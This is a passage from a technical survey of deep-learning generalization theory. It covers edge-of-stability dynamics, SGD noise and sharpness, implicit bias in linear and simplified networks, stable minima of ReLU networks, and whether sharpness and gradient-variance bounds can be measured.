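The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley that slopes down slightly in the direction of increasing y. The sharpness on this floor is y. Gradient descent makes the updates

$$x\to(1-\eta y)\,x,\qquad y\to y+\eta\left(\varepsilon-\tfrac12x^2\right)$$

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is about 6.67. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.003 per step. Once y passes 6.67, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. When |x| exceeds about 0.14, x²/2 is larger than ε, so y falls until it is below the threshold and x shrinks again.

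The same thing happens in a neural network through the third derivative of the loss. If the weights oscillate by ±x along the sharpest direction, the oscillation's first-order effect on the gradient cancels out on average. What remains is an extra term (x²/2)∇λ, where ∇λ is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. A descent step moves the other way and so reduces the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillations to get a smooth path that they call the central flow:

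$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla\lambda(w)\right]$$

The variance σ² is zero while λ is below 2/η. Once λ reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value needed to stop λ from rising.

The derivation of this equation is informal, but the equation accurately predicted the smoothed path of gradient descent on several practical architectures. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss failed at the edge of stability, where gradient descent departs most from gradient flow. So its penalty on squared gradients does not explain what limits sharpness in full-batch training at large learning rates.

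*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a setting in which gradient descent approaches the central flow. In this setting, the loss consists of a steep valley plus a much weaker slope of size ε along its floor. The oscillations then take a few steps, the rise and fall of sharpness takes about 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. The derivation is systematic but not a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This assumption can fail in artificial cases. In the two-weight example above, if x starts at exactly zero, it stays there, no oscillation begins, and y keeps rising past the threshold.

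This explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises, which Cohen and colleagues leave open. It also doesn't distinguish solutions that generalize from those that don't, because the limit 2/η depends only on the learning rate and so is the same for true and random labels.

With SGD, sharpness settles below 2/η, and further below with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it Batch Sharpness:

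$$\frac{\mathbb E_B\left[g_B^{\top}H_B\,g_B\right]}{\mathbb E_B\left[\|g_B\|^2\right]}$$

Batch Sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, giving more weight to batches with larger gradients. It equals 4 and 2 for the two minima in the table above. Only the first value exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so it correctly predicts which minimum SGD leaves. In networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

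A value of 2/η is not enough by itself to show that curvature is the limiting factor. SGD with a constant learning rate always oscillates because of its noise, even in flat regions, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that a different ratio then equals 2/η whatever the curvature. They therefore raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. The loss spiked only if they made the change after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, which supports the view that curvature is the limiting factor at that stage.

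Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness ends up lower. Let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Training raises y by ηα per step, while oscillations of size x lower it by ηβx²/2. The two balance when the average of x² is 2α/β. Each step also multiplies x by −(1 + ηy) and adds gradient noise of variance σ_u² along the sharpest direction. The noise would make the oscillations grow, so x² can remain steady only if y is negative. Solving for y gives

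$$\lambda\approx\frac2\eta-\frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

The derivation treats α, β and the sharpest direction as constant and assumes that only one direction is at the edge of stability. Liao and colleagues tested its prediction on networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2/η = 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full-batch gradient descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the reduction in sharpness scaled with batch size b as b^(−1.27), compared with a predicted b^(−1). The predicted size of the reduction is sensitive to how one measures α, so the experiments mainly test how the reduction changes with batch size.

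In this mechanism, more gradient noise causes lower sharpness, which is a problem for bounds that require both to be small. Wang and Mao's closed form contains the product of gradient variance and the trace of the Hessian. Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 50 lowered the fully connected network's sharpness by 8%, but at any given weights it makes the batch noise at least 20 times larger. Unless the trace fell far more than the largest eigenvalue, or the single-example gradients became much more alike, the bound would get worse for the same number of steps, even though smaller batches usually improve generalization.

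### How noise near a minimum reduces sharpness

Noise can also reduce sharpness away from the edge of stability. The clearest case is label noise, where each training step adds fresh noise of variance s² to the labels. If the loss is half the squared error and the weights already fit the original labels, the gradients still don't vanish, because the labels keep changing. Their covariance is then s²H/b, so there is more noise in sharper directions.

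In a direction with curvature λ, each step adds η²s²λ/b to the mean squared displacement, while the slope of the loss removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. These effects balance at a mean square of ηs²/(2b), which is the same for every curved direction. The third-derivative effect from the edge of stability then acts in all of these directions together, and SGD behaves as if it were minimizing

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta s^2}{4b}\operatorname{tr}H(w)$$

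Unlike the penalty of Smith and colleagues, this one still affects SGD once the model fits the training data exactly. SGD can therefore move towards flatter solutions along a connected set of solutions that all fit the data exactly.

But flatter solutions need not generalize better. Suppose a model with weights u and v multiplies its input by uv, and is trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1. It fits the example whenever uv = 1, and the trace of the Hessian is then u² + v². Label noise would move the weights from (4, 0.25), where the trace is about 16, towards (1, 1), where it is 2. Sharpness, measured by the trace, falls eightfold, but the model makes the same predictions, so its test loss does not change. Sharpness can depend in this way on how the model is written, which Lan and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt explanations based on sharpness.

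Blanc and colleagues (2019), Damian and colleagues (2021) and Li and colleagues (2022) analyzed this drift mathematically. Cohen and colleagues point out that analyses like these apply only in limits such as a vanishing learning rate, and only once the loss is near zero. Ordinary training also keeps the labels fixed, so the noise disappears and the drift stops once the model fits the training data exactly.

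Before that point, ordinary SGD still has noise from its batches, and many analyses assume that the covariance of this noise is proportional to the Hessian, as it is with label noise. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) shows that this can't hold in general. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the gradient covariance by 100. For cross-entropy, the usual justification for the assumption requires the network to assign probability 1 to every training label, which it can't do with finite weights.

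They derive a different relationship for fully connected layers late in training, where the noise covariance is proportional to the average squared Hessian of single examples. If the examples have curvatures 0 and 4 at one minimum and 2 and 2 at another, the average squared curvatures are 8 and 4, so the noise is greater near the first minimum even though the ordinary Hessians are equal. This is also why SGD cannot stay at the first minimum. In experiments, noise variance along each direction in a layer grew roughly as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, and Zhang, Yang and Tu prove that it lies between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds.

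These results strengthen the case that SGD's noise is largest in sharp directions, but the derivation describes the noise at given weights and doesn't establish where training will end. It also relies on gradients being small and on pairs of examples from the same class producing similar activity in the network. All the quantities are again averages over training examples.

### Agreement between examples brings in the data

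The mechanisms described so far depend mainly on the learning rate, the batch size and the local shape of the loss, not on what distinguishes true labels from random ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski base their explanation on the data, starting from the idea that similar examples have similar gradients. Training therefore moves the weights further in directions that help many examples than in directions that help only one. Because many examples contribute to the large updates, removing any one of them changes the result little.

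Their linear model with six weights also shows how agreement affects gradient variance. The four training examples share a feature in the "real" data but have only private features in the "random" data. Let r be the prediction error on each training example, which starts at 1 and is the same for all four throughout full-batch training.

| | Real data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared length of single-example gradients | 2r² | r² |
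| Squared length of the average gradient | 1.25r² | 0.25r² |
| Empirical gradient variance | 0.75r² | 0.75r² |
| Share of the error removed per step | 1.25η | 0.25η |

We can measure how much the gradients agree by dividing the squared length of their average by the average of their squared lengths. This ratio is 0.625 for the real data and 0.25 for the random data, where the four gradients are at right angles to one another. But at any given error, the gradient variance is the same for both datasets, because the private features cause all of it.

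The difference arises because the error shrinks five times as fast with the shared feature. For small learning rates, the sum of η² times the variance over the whole run is about 0.3η for the real data and 1.5η for the random data. Generalization bounds contain such sums. The sum here is smaller for the real data because of the shared feature, a property of the data, and we can determine this without measuring the variance during training.

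The calculation is possible because the inputs contain the shared feature from the start and a linear model's gradients always point along its inputs. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the hidden layers, which change during training. Two photographs of cats may have little in common pixel by pixel, and whether their gradients point in the same direction depends on what the network has already learned. To derive this agreement between gradients, a theory would have to track how the hidden features form from the random starting weights.

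## In which models is the whole path from training to test error proved?

In a linear model the features are fixed, so theorists can derive the weights gradient descent reaches and then calculate their test error. For a few kinds of simplified neural network, they can do the same, or at least narrow down which weights training can end at.

### Linear regression and the smallest-norm fit

A linear model's gradient on one example is a multiple of the input vector, so each update adds a linear combination of training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of the training inputs.

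Suppose that training ends at weights w that fit the data exactly, and let v be any other exact fit. The difference v − w gives a prediction of zero on every training input, so it is at right angles to all of them and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

$$\|v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v-w\|^2$$

so w is the shortest exact fit, whatever the batch size.

Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example with input (3, 4) and label 5. Gradient descent from zero can only reach multiples of (3, 4), and the multiple that fits is (0.6, 0.8). If the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), the model is right on every new input. But the weights (5/3, 0) fit the example equally well. If those are the true weights, gradient descent still finds (0.6, 0.8), and the squared weight error is (16/15)² + 0.8² = 16/9. This is also the mean squared prediction error on new inputs whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance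 1. The training dynamics lead to the same solution in both cases, so whether it generalizes depends on which weights generated the data.

### When fitting noise does little harm

With noisy labels, an exact fit must also fit the noise. Bartlett, Long and two coauthors worked out when this is harmless, or "benign", in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The conditions use two measures of how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

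$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. Label noise of variance σ² then adds error of order σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

For example, suppose the inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001, and n is 1,000. Then r₀/n is 0.02, k*/n is 0.01 and n/R_{k*} is 0.001, so the noise adds about 1% of its variance to the test error. With 2,000 weak directions of the same total variance, n/R_{k*} would be 0.5 and the noise would increase the test error substantially.

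The noise is harmless because the model fits it in the weak directions. These are so numerous that the weak parts of any two training inputs are almost at right angles, so the model can correct its error on one example without affecting its predictions elsewhere. In the strong directions, the smallest-norm fit behaves almost like ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The penalty's strength is the total weak variance. Here that is 10, which is small compared with n = 1,000, so the penalty shrinks the strong weights by only about 1%.

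Even in linear models, these results may not hold for other norms and input distributions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies exact fits that minimize norms other than the Euclidean one, and shows that overfitting can be benign for Gaussian inputs and harmful for others, or the reverse.

The assumption that a model is linear in its weights fails in practical networks. Even one or two rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) change the outcome. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the solution for such models on very high-dimensional data. The solution depends on a subset of the training examples, which is determined by the data and has no counterpart in linear regression.

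### Logistic regression and the largest margin

Logistic regression predicts the class from the sign of w·x and minimizes the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, making it longer always lowers the loss. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow forever, and only their direction converges.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a small enough learning rate, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Once y w·x is large, an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−y w·x), so as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary contribute more to the gradient than all the others.

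A classical leave-one-out argument proves the bounding claim. Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector with y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example, and let c be the length of the longest input. If we remove each example in turn, retrain the maximum-margin classifier on the rest, and test it on the removed example, it makes at most c²‖ŵ‖² mistakes in total. The expected error rate after training on n examples is therefore at most the expected value of c²‖ŵ‖² for n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1.

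We can check this on Chatterjee and Zielinski's linear model, using all five examples. On the "real" data, where the examples share a feature, c² is 2 and ‖ŵ‖² is 5/6, so the bound is 1.67 and allows at most one mistake. The retrained classifiers make none. On the "random" data, c² is 1 and ‖ŵ‖² is 5, so the bound allows mistakes on all five examples. Each retrained classifier outputs zero on the removed example, which is no better than guessing.

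So for linear classifiers the argument is complete if the data have a large margin. But convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the final direction shrinks like 1/log t, so increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million only halves it. Practical training stops long before convergence. Practical networks also aren't linear. Others have extended the result to wide two-layer networks, but Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that none of these results gives a generalization bound when the labels are noisy.

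### Very wide networks

If a network's weights barely move from their starting values w₀, its output is almost a linear function of them:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Training is then linear regression with the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) as a fixed list of features, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest change in weights, w − w₀. Very wide networks with suitable starting weights behave like this because small changes to many neurons can add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this the kernel regime, after the kernel matrix of dot products between the examples' feature vectors.

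In 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues used this to bound the test error of wide two-layer ReLU networks. For inputs of length 1, the main term of their bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{n}},\qquad H_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j\;\frac{\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)}{2\pi}$$

where y is the list of training labels. The fraction in H_ij is the probability that a neuron with random weights is active on both inputs. Up to scale, yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared distance that the weights must move to fit the labels. Anyone can calculate it from the data before training.

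This quantity separates true from random labels. For random labels of +1 and −1, the average value of yᵀH⁻¹y is the trace of H⁻¹, which is at least 2n because every diagonal entry of H is 1/2. The bound is then around 2 or more, which is vacuous. But if the labels are a linear function β·x of the inputs, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 4‖β‖², however many examples there are. With ‖β‖ = 10 and 50,000 examples, the bound is at most 0.13.

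This comes close to a full explanation for a neural network. Training provably fits the data, the solution has a formula, and the bound is small for some labels and vacuous for others. But the width must grow as a high power of n, which keeps the features almost fixed. Practical networks change their features substantially and often do better because of it. Theorists still use the kernel regime because it permits complete proofs. For example, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives error bounds for wide two-layer networks that stop training early, as part of an analysis of two nested learning problems. In its synthetic experiments, performance improved when the starting weights allowed the network to leave the kernel regime.

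### Diagonal linear networks

Diagonal linear networks are among the simplest models that leave the kernel regime. They still predict β·x, but each coordinate of β is a difference of two squared weights, $\beta_j=w_{+,j}^2-w_{-,j}^2$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight, so large weights grow faster than small ones. This favours solutions in which a few coordinates of β are much larger than the rest.

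If all weights start at α, gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, ends at the exact fit that minimizes a known function of β. For large α, this function behaves like the Euclidean norm. As α tends to zero, it behaves like the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Minimizing the ℓ₁ norm tends to produce sparse solutions, in which many coordinates are zero.

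In the example with input (3, 4) and label 5, a very small α leads to the weights (0, 1.25) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The first solution is correct if the true weights are (0, 1.25). But if they are (5/3, 0), which is just as sparse, its squared weight error is 4.34, compared with 16/9 (about 1.78) for ordinary linear regression. Sparse true weights therefore don't guarantee a small error with a single example, because the data must also be sufficient to identify which weights are nonzero.

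Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, asked how SGD differs from full-batch training here. They modelled SGD as a continuous path with noise of the same structure as batch noise. With high probability, this path converges to an exact fit that minimizes the same function as before, but with a smaller α in each coordinate j:

$$\alpha_{\infty,j}=\alpha\,\exp\left(-2\eta\,s_j\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\right)$$

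Here s_j is the mean square of input coordinate j, and L(t) is the training loss at time t. SGD therefore finds a sparser solution than gradient descent from the same initialization, and the effect is stronger when the loss falls more slowly.

The integral of the loss depends on the whole training path, as does the summed gradient variance in the bound of Neu and colleagues. But Pesme and colleagues also bound the integral from above and below using only α, the number of coordinates and the smallest ℓ₁ norm of any exact fit, so we can know that the effect occurs without training the model.

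They tested the formula on 40 noiseless examples with 100 coordinates, of which five mattered. SGD had a lower test loss than gradient descent over a range of starting scales. When they restarted gradient descent from the smaller α computed from an SGD run, it ended at almost the same solution as SGD. For comparison, the smallest-norm fit in ordinary linear regression would on average remove only 40% of the squared weight error, because 40 examples determine 40 of the 100 directions.

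Results on sparse recovery complete the argument. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) cites an earlier proof that SGD with label noise on a diagonal network recovers the true weights from on the order of k ln d examples, where d is the number of weights and k is the number that are nonzero. For k = 5 and d = 10,000, k ln d is only about 46, although the proof does not specify the constant factor.

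Much of the later work removes simplifications. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis from continuous paths to discrete gradient steps in networks with more than two layers. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) gives sharp bounds on how far the solution is from the smallest ℓ₁ norm at a given α, and its experiments suggest that networks with three or more layers are more strongly biased toward sparse solutions. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites theory in which large steps systematically help SGD on sparse problems but harm full-batch gradient descent.

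All of these models are still linear in the input, and each weight affects only one input coordinate, so the relevant features must already be among those coordinates. A practical image classifier has to construct its features from pixels, and these proofs don't describe that process.

### Stable minima of ReLU networks with one input

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which functions are possible at a point where gradient descent with learning rate η can settle, rather than following training to its end. Such a point must have sharpness of at most 2/η. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and take a single number x as input, so the graph of the output f is made of straight pieces.

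For squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. One is the average over the training examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least

$$1+2\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx$$

The integral adds up the changes in slope at the kinks of the curve, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that depends only on the training inputs. The other part of the Hessian contains the prediction errors, and it can lower the sharpness by at most 2a√(2L), where the inputs lie between −a and a (with a at least 1) and L is the training loss. Since the sharpness is at most 2/η, it follows that

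$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+a\sqrt{2L}$$

A large learning rate therefore allows only curves with little total bending, however many neurons the network has. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], g is about 0.14 at the centre, so with η = 0.5 and zero training loss, kinks near the centre can change the slope by at most about 11 in total.

A curve that passes through n noisy labels must bend far more. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart and their labels differ by about the noise level σ, so the slope between them is of order σn. The slope changes by about that much at almost every one of the n points, so the changes add up to order σn². Gradient descent therefore can't settle at an exact fit to noisy labels unless its learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller.

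Curves with limited bending form a small enough class for uniform convergence to bound the generalization gap, which is at most of order n^(−2/5) away from the ends of the data. If the network also has a training loss no higher than that of the true function, its mean squared error against the true function is of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithms. This is close to the best rate any method can achieve for such functions. No kernel method, including a network in the kernel regime, can guarantee a rate better than n^(−3/4) for them. (The paper prints n^(−2/3), but the classical result for such methods gives n^(−3/4).) Increasing the number of examples n from 1,000 to 100,000 divides n^(−4/5) by about 40 and n^(−3/4) by about 32.

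Qiao and colleagues' claim about the dynamics covers only where training can stop. They don't prove that gradient descent reaches a stable solution with a low enough training loss, though it did in their experiments for a wide range of learning rates. If the learning rate is too large, the stable curves are too smooth to follow the true function, and the error rises again.

### More inputs and the shape of the data

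The weight g(x) becomes very small near the ends of the data. For inputs spread over [−1, 1], it is about 800 times smaller at 0.9 than at the centre. A neuron whose kink lies near the ends is active on few examples, so it contributes little to the Hessian even if its weights are large. This affects only two short intervals when there is one input variable, but most of the data when there are many.

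*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, and flat cuts can slice off exponentially many separate caps. A stable network can give each cap its own neuron with large weights, which the paper calls "neural shattering". The paper proves that the generalization gap of stable solutions is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)) and, in the worst case, at least of order n^(−2/(d+1)). Solutions with small weights, such as those found with weight decay, have a bound of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

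The table shows by what factor the number of examples must grow to halve each bound.

| Input dimension d | Stable solutions, upper bound | Stable solutions, lower bound | Small weights, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 47 million | 16 |

The true rate for stable solutions lies between the two bounds. In more than seven dimensions, even the lower bound shrinks more slowly than the bound for small weights, so flatness provably gives a weaker guarantee than small weights do.

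Liang and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with 10 inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, training settled near the edge of stability, but most neurons were active on at most 10% of the examples. The squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

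A uniform ball is a poor model of natural data, however. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows how the guarantee depends on the geometry of the inputs. If the inputs lie on a collection of m-dimensional balls within a larger space, the bound on the gap is of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. A neuron can use only the part of its weight vector that lies along these balls, so it has fewer ways to isolate single examples.

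Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the opposite extreme. A flat cut can separate any one of them from all the others, so a network with one neuron per example can fit any labels. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that such a network can have a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest label. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable at any learning rate up to about 1.99. Flatness therefore does not guarantee low test error in this case. If the hidden neurons have no biases, however, uniform data on a sphere again have a bound of about n^(−1/4).

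They trained networks with the same settings on noisy data in 50 dimensions, drawn either from a sphere or from a union of 20 lines. The error against the true function was 1.02 on the sphere, with a noise variance of 1, and 0.07 on the lines. They also used the same function to label 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent soon fitted the Gaussian data exactly, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps.

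These bounds depend on the inputs and the learning rate, but not on whether the labels follow a pattern. If the bound is small for some images, it is also small when those images have random labels, and gradient descent at that learning rate can't memorize the random labels. But Zhang and colleagues trained networks that memorized random labels on CIFAR-10 without changing the learning-rate schedule. A bound of this kind would therefore have to be vacuous for those networks. The theory covers two-layer networks with squared loss, whereas theirs were deeper and trained with cross-entropy.

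Qiao and Wang showed that the choice of loss matters even for networks with one input variable, because the curvature of logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, shrinks exponentially as the size of the network's output grows. For any labels on n evenly spaced inputs, they constructed a network that fits the labels with outputs of ±γ and has a sharpness of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 1,000 examples and γ = 30, this is about three millionths, up to a constant. So with logistic loss, unlike squared loss, a network can memorize noise at a point where the loss is almost perfectly flat.

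In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not end at such solutions, particularly with more data. They proved that the gap vanishes if the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n. Under further conditions, stable solutions have near-optimal error in the region where the true class probabilities are uncertain. But this last result needs an assumption about the size of the weights, and they do not prove that gradient descent satisfies it.

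### A bound from the local shape of the loss

The results on stable minima cover networks with at most two layers. For deep networks, *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization* (Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) proves both that training ends in a certain region and that networks in this region have a small gap between training and test error.

The region consists of all weights within a distance δ of K sets of local minima of the population loss. The proof first shows that SGD with added Gaussian noise eventually enters the region, because the noise gives it a positive probability of moving there from anywhere. As the learning rate falls, the steps become too short to leave. The probability that SGD stays until the end approaches 1 under suitable conditions. If it does stay, uniform convergence over this region alone bounds the gap by a quantity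 of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{q\,(1+\log K)}+P\,N\,\delta\,\sqrt{\log h}\,\log n}{\sqrt n}$$

where q is the largest dimension of the sets of minima, N the number of layers, h the largest width, and P the largest product of the layers' spectral norms in the region. The number of minima matters little. A million instead of one makes the first term about four times larger. The total number of weights does not appear, although P, δ and q may depend on it. For a two-layer example with h inputs and h hidden neurons, the bound grows like √h, or roughly the fourth root of the number of weights.

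The assumptions are much stronger than for the simpler models:

- The noise has at least a fixed minimum variance in every direction at all weights. Real batch noise vanishes when a network fits its training data exactly.
- The population loss is smooth near its minima and convex along paths towards them. Theorists have shown related properties only for particular architectures or very wide networks.
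- The learning rate falls steadily towards zero, and both n and the number of steps are large enough, with thresholds that depend on the network.

The most important assumption is that the minima are minima of the population loss. With random labels, no network does better than guessing on new data, so a network near such a minimum makes unconfident predictions. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained fitted every random label and had a gap of 90 points between training and test error. So either SGD did not stay near such minima, or δ and P must be so large that the bound is vacuous. Applying the theorem to true labels would require showing that training on photographs ends near a minimum of the population loss, which is close to what the theorem was meant to explain.

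## Can the quantities be measured, and do they track test error?

The proofs above don't cover practical deep networks, so researchers have to train these networks and measure the quantities in the bounds. Sharpness and gradient variance on the training set are fairly easy to measure, and they predict test error in some experiments but not in others. The quantities in Neu and colleagues' theorem are much harder to measure, because they depend on unseen data and on averages over many training sets.

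### What a measurement requires

The population-centred variance V_t compares each batch gradient with the population gradient, which we can only estimate from held-out examples. For example, training for 10,000 steps with batches of 60 requires 600,000 single-example gradients. Estimating the population gradient from 10,000 held-out images at every step would require 100 million, about 170 times as many. Estimating the gradient sensitivity Γ_t takes even more computation, because we must recompute the gradient at many noisy copies of the weights.

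The theorem also averages V_t, Γ_t and the penalty over possible training sets. To estimate these averages, we would have to retrain the network on several independent data sets, but a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 has only one training set. We could split it into parts and train a network on each, but with less data, those networks would generalize worse than the ones we want to study.

### Sharpness depends on how the weights are written

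Researchers can estimate the trace of the Hessian from the training set alone, but two networks that compute the same function can have very different traces. In the earlier model that multiplies its input by uv, with the loss ½(uv − 1)², the trace at a solution is u² + v², which varies among the solutions with uv = 1.

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product uv | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
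| Rise in loss from noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each weight | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss from noise with a standard deviation of 10% of each weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that networks of rectified linear units have the same freedom. If we multiply the weights entering a hidden layer by a positive number α and divide the weights leaving it by α, the network's outputs don't change. But this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. It also divides the gradient for the incoming weights by α and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by α, so gradient variance depends on the scaling too.

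So a sharp solution can generalize as well as a flat one. Sharpness could still correlate with test error among the solutions SGD reaches, since SGD does not rescale layers arbitrarily.

A common reply is to make the noise added to each weight proportional to that weight's size, as in the last row of the table. The loss then rises by the same amount for both versions of the model. Sharpness measured this way is called adaptive sharpness. The theorem of Neu and colleagues doesn't allow such noise, because the noise depends on the run's final weights and therefore on the training set.

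Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer makes it more confident without changing its predicted classes, and both the cross-entropy and the adaptive sharpness fall towards zero. One remedy is to divide the outputs for each image by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness.

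### Measuring gradient variance in a single run

To avoid retraining, Wang and Mao fixed the starting weights and the batch order, then trained once on the full data set. Nothing in this run is random, so they could estimate the variance, which they call gradient dispersion, from the gradients within a batch.

This shortcut makes the bound easy to compute, but it measures only how much the training gradients differ from one another. It leaves out the distance between the average training gradient and the population gradient, which can remain large after a network has memorized its data. One run also can't show how much the gradients would change with a new training set.

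Wang and Mao used this method to estimate their closed-form bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They varied network width and the share of random labels in both the training and test sets. In each case, the estimated bound followed the trend of the measured generalization gap. It also fell as the networks became wider, whereas classical capacity bounds grow.

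They then tracked accuracy alongside the variance, which falls, rises and falls again when some labels are random. Training and test accuracy rose together during the first fall and began to diverge as the variance rose. During the second fall, training accuracy reached its maximum and test accuracy its minimum.

Wang and Mao call this a double descent of gradient dispersion. The low point between the two descents roughly marks where memorization begins, and it tends to come earlier for simpler data and cleaner labels. The variance can indicate a change in what the network is learning, but only if we track it from the start of training, because it can be low both before and after memorization.

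They also compared their definition of variance with that of Neu and colleagues by training 20 networks with different random seeds on a tenth of MNIST. Their own variance was much larger early in training, because it measures distance from one average gradient shared by all runs. Later, the two were almost equal. Which theorem had the smaller information term depended on the virtual noise. When the noise was large, the term of Neu and colleagues was smaller at first but larger later, because the gradient sensitivity grows as the noise accumulates.

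### The bound moves the wrong way with batch size

Wang and Mao also noticed that batch size and learning rate each move the two main parts of their bound in opposite directions. Larger batches reduced the part that depends on gradient variance, but they led to sharper solutions, which increased the other part. Whether the whole bound rises or falls therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

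Peng and colleagues tested Wang and Mao's bound with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As they reduced the batch size, the true generalization gap fell but the bound rose. The sharpness part of the bound followed the gap to some extent, but the variance part moved in the opposite direction.

The closed form makes this failure unsurprising. It is proportional to the cube root of

$$T\,h\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\mathbb E[\mathbb V_t]$$

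where T is the number of steps, h the expected trace of the Hessian and 𝕍_t the gradient variance. Suppose we halve the batch size but keep the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. T doubles, and the sum has twice as many terms. If batch noise dominates, each term is also about twice as large. The whole product becomes eight times larger, so the bound doubles unless the Hessian trace also falls. To keep the bound from rising at all, the trace would have to fall to an eighth of its previous value.

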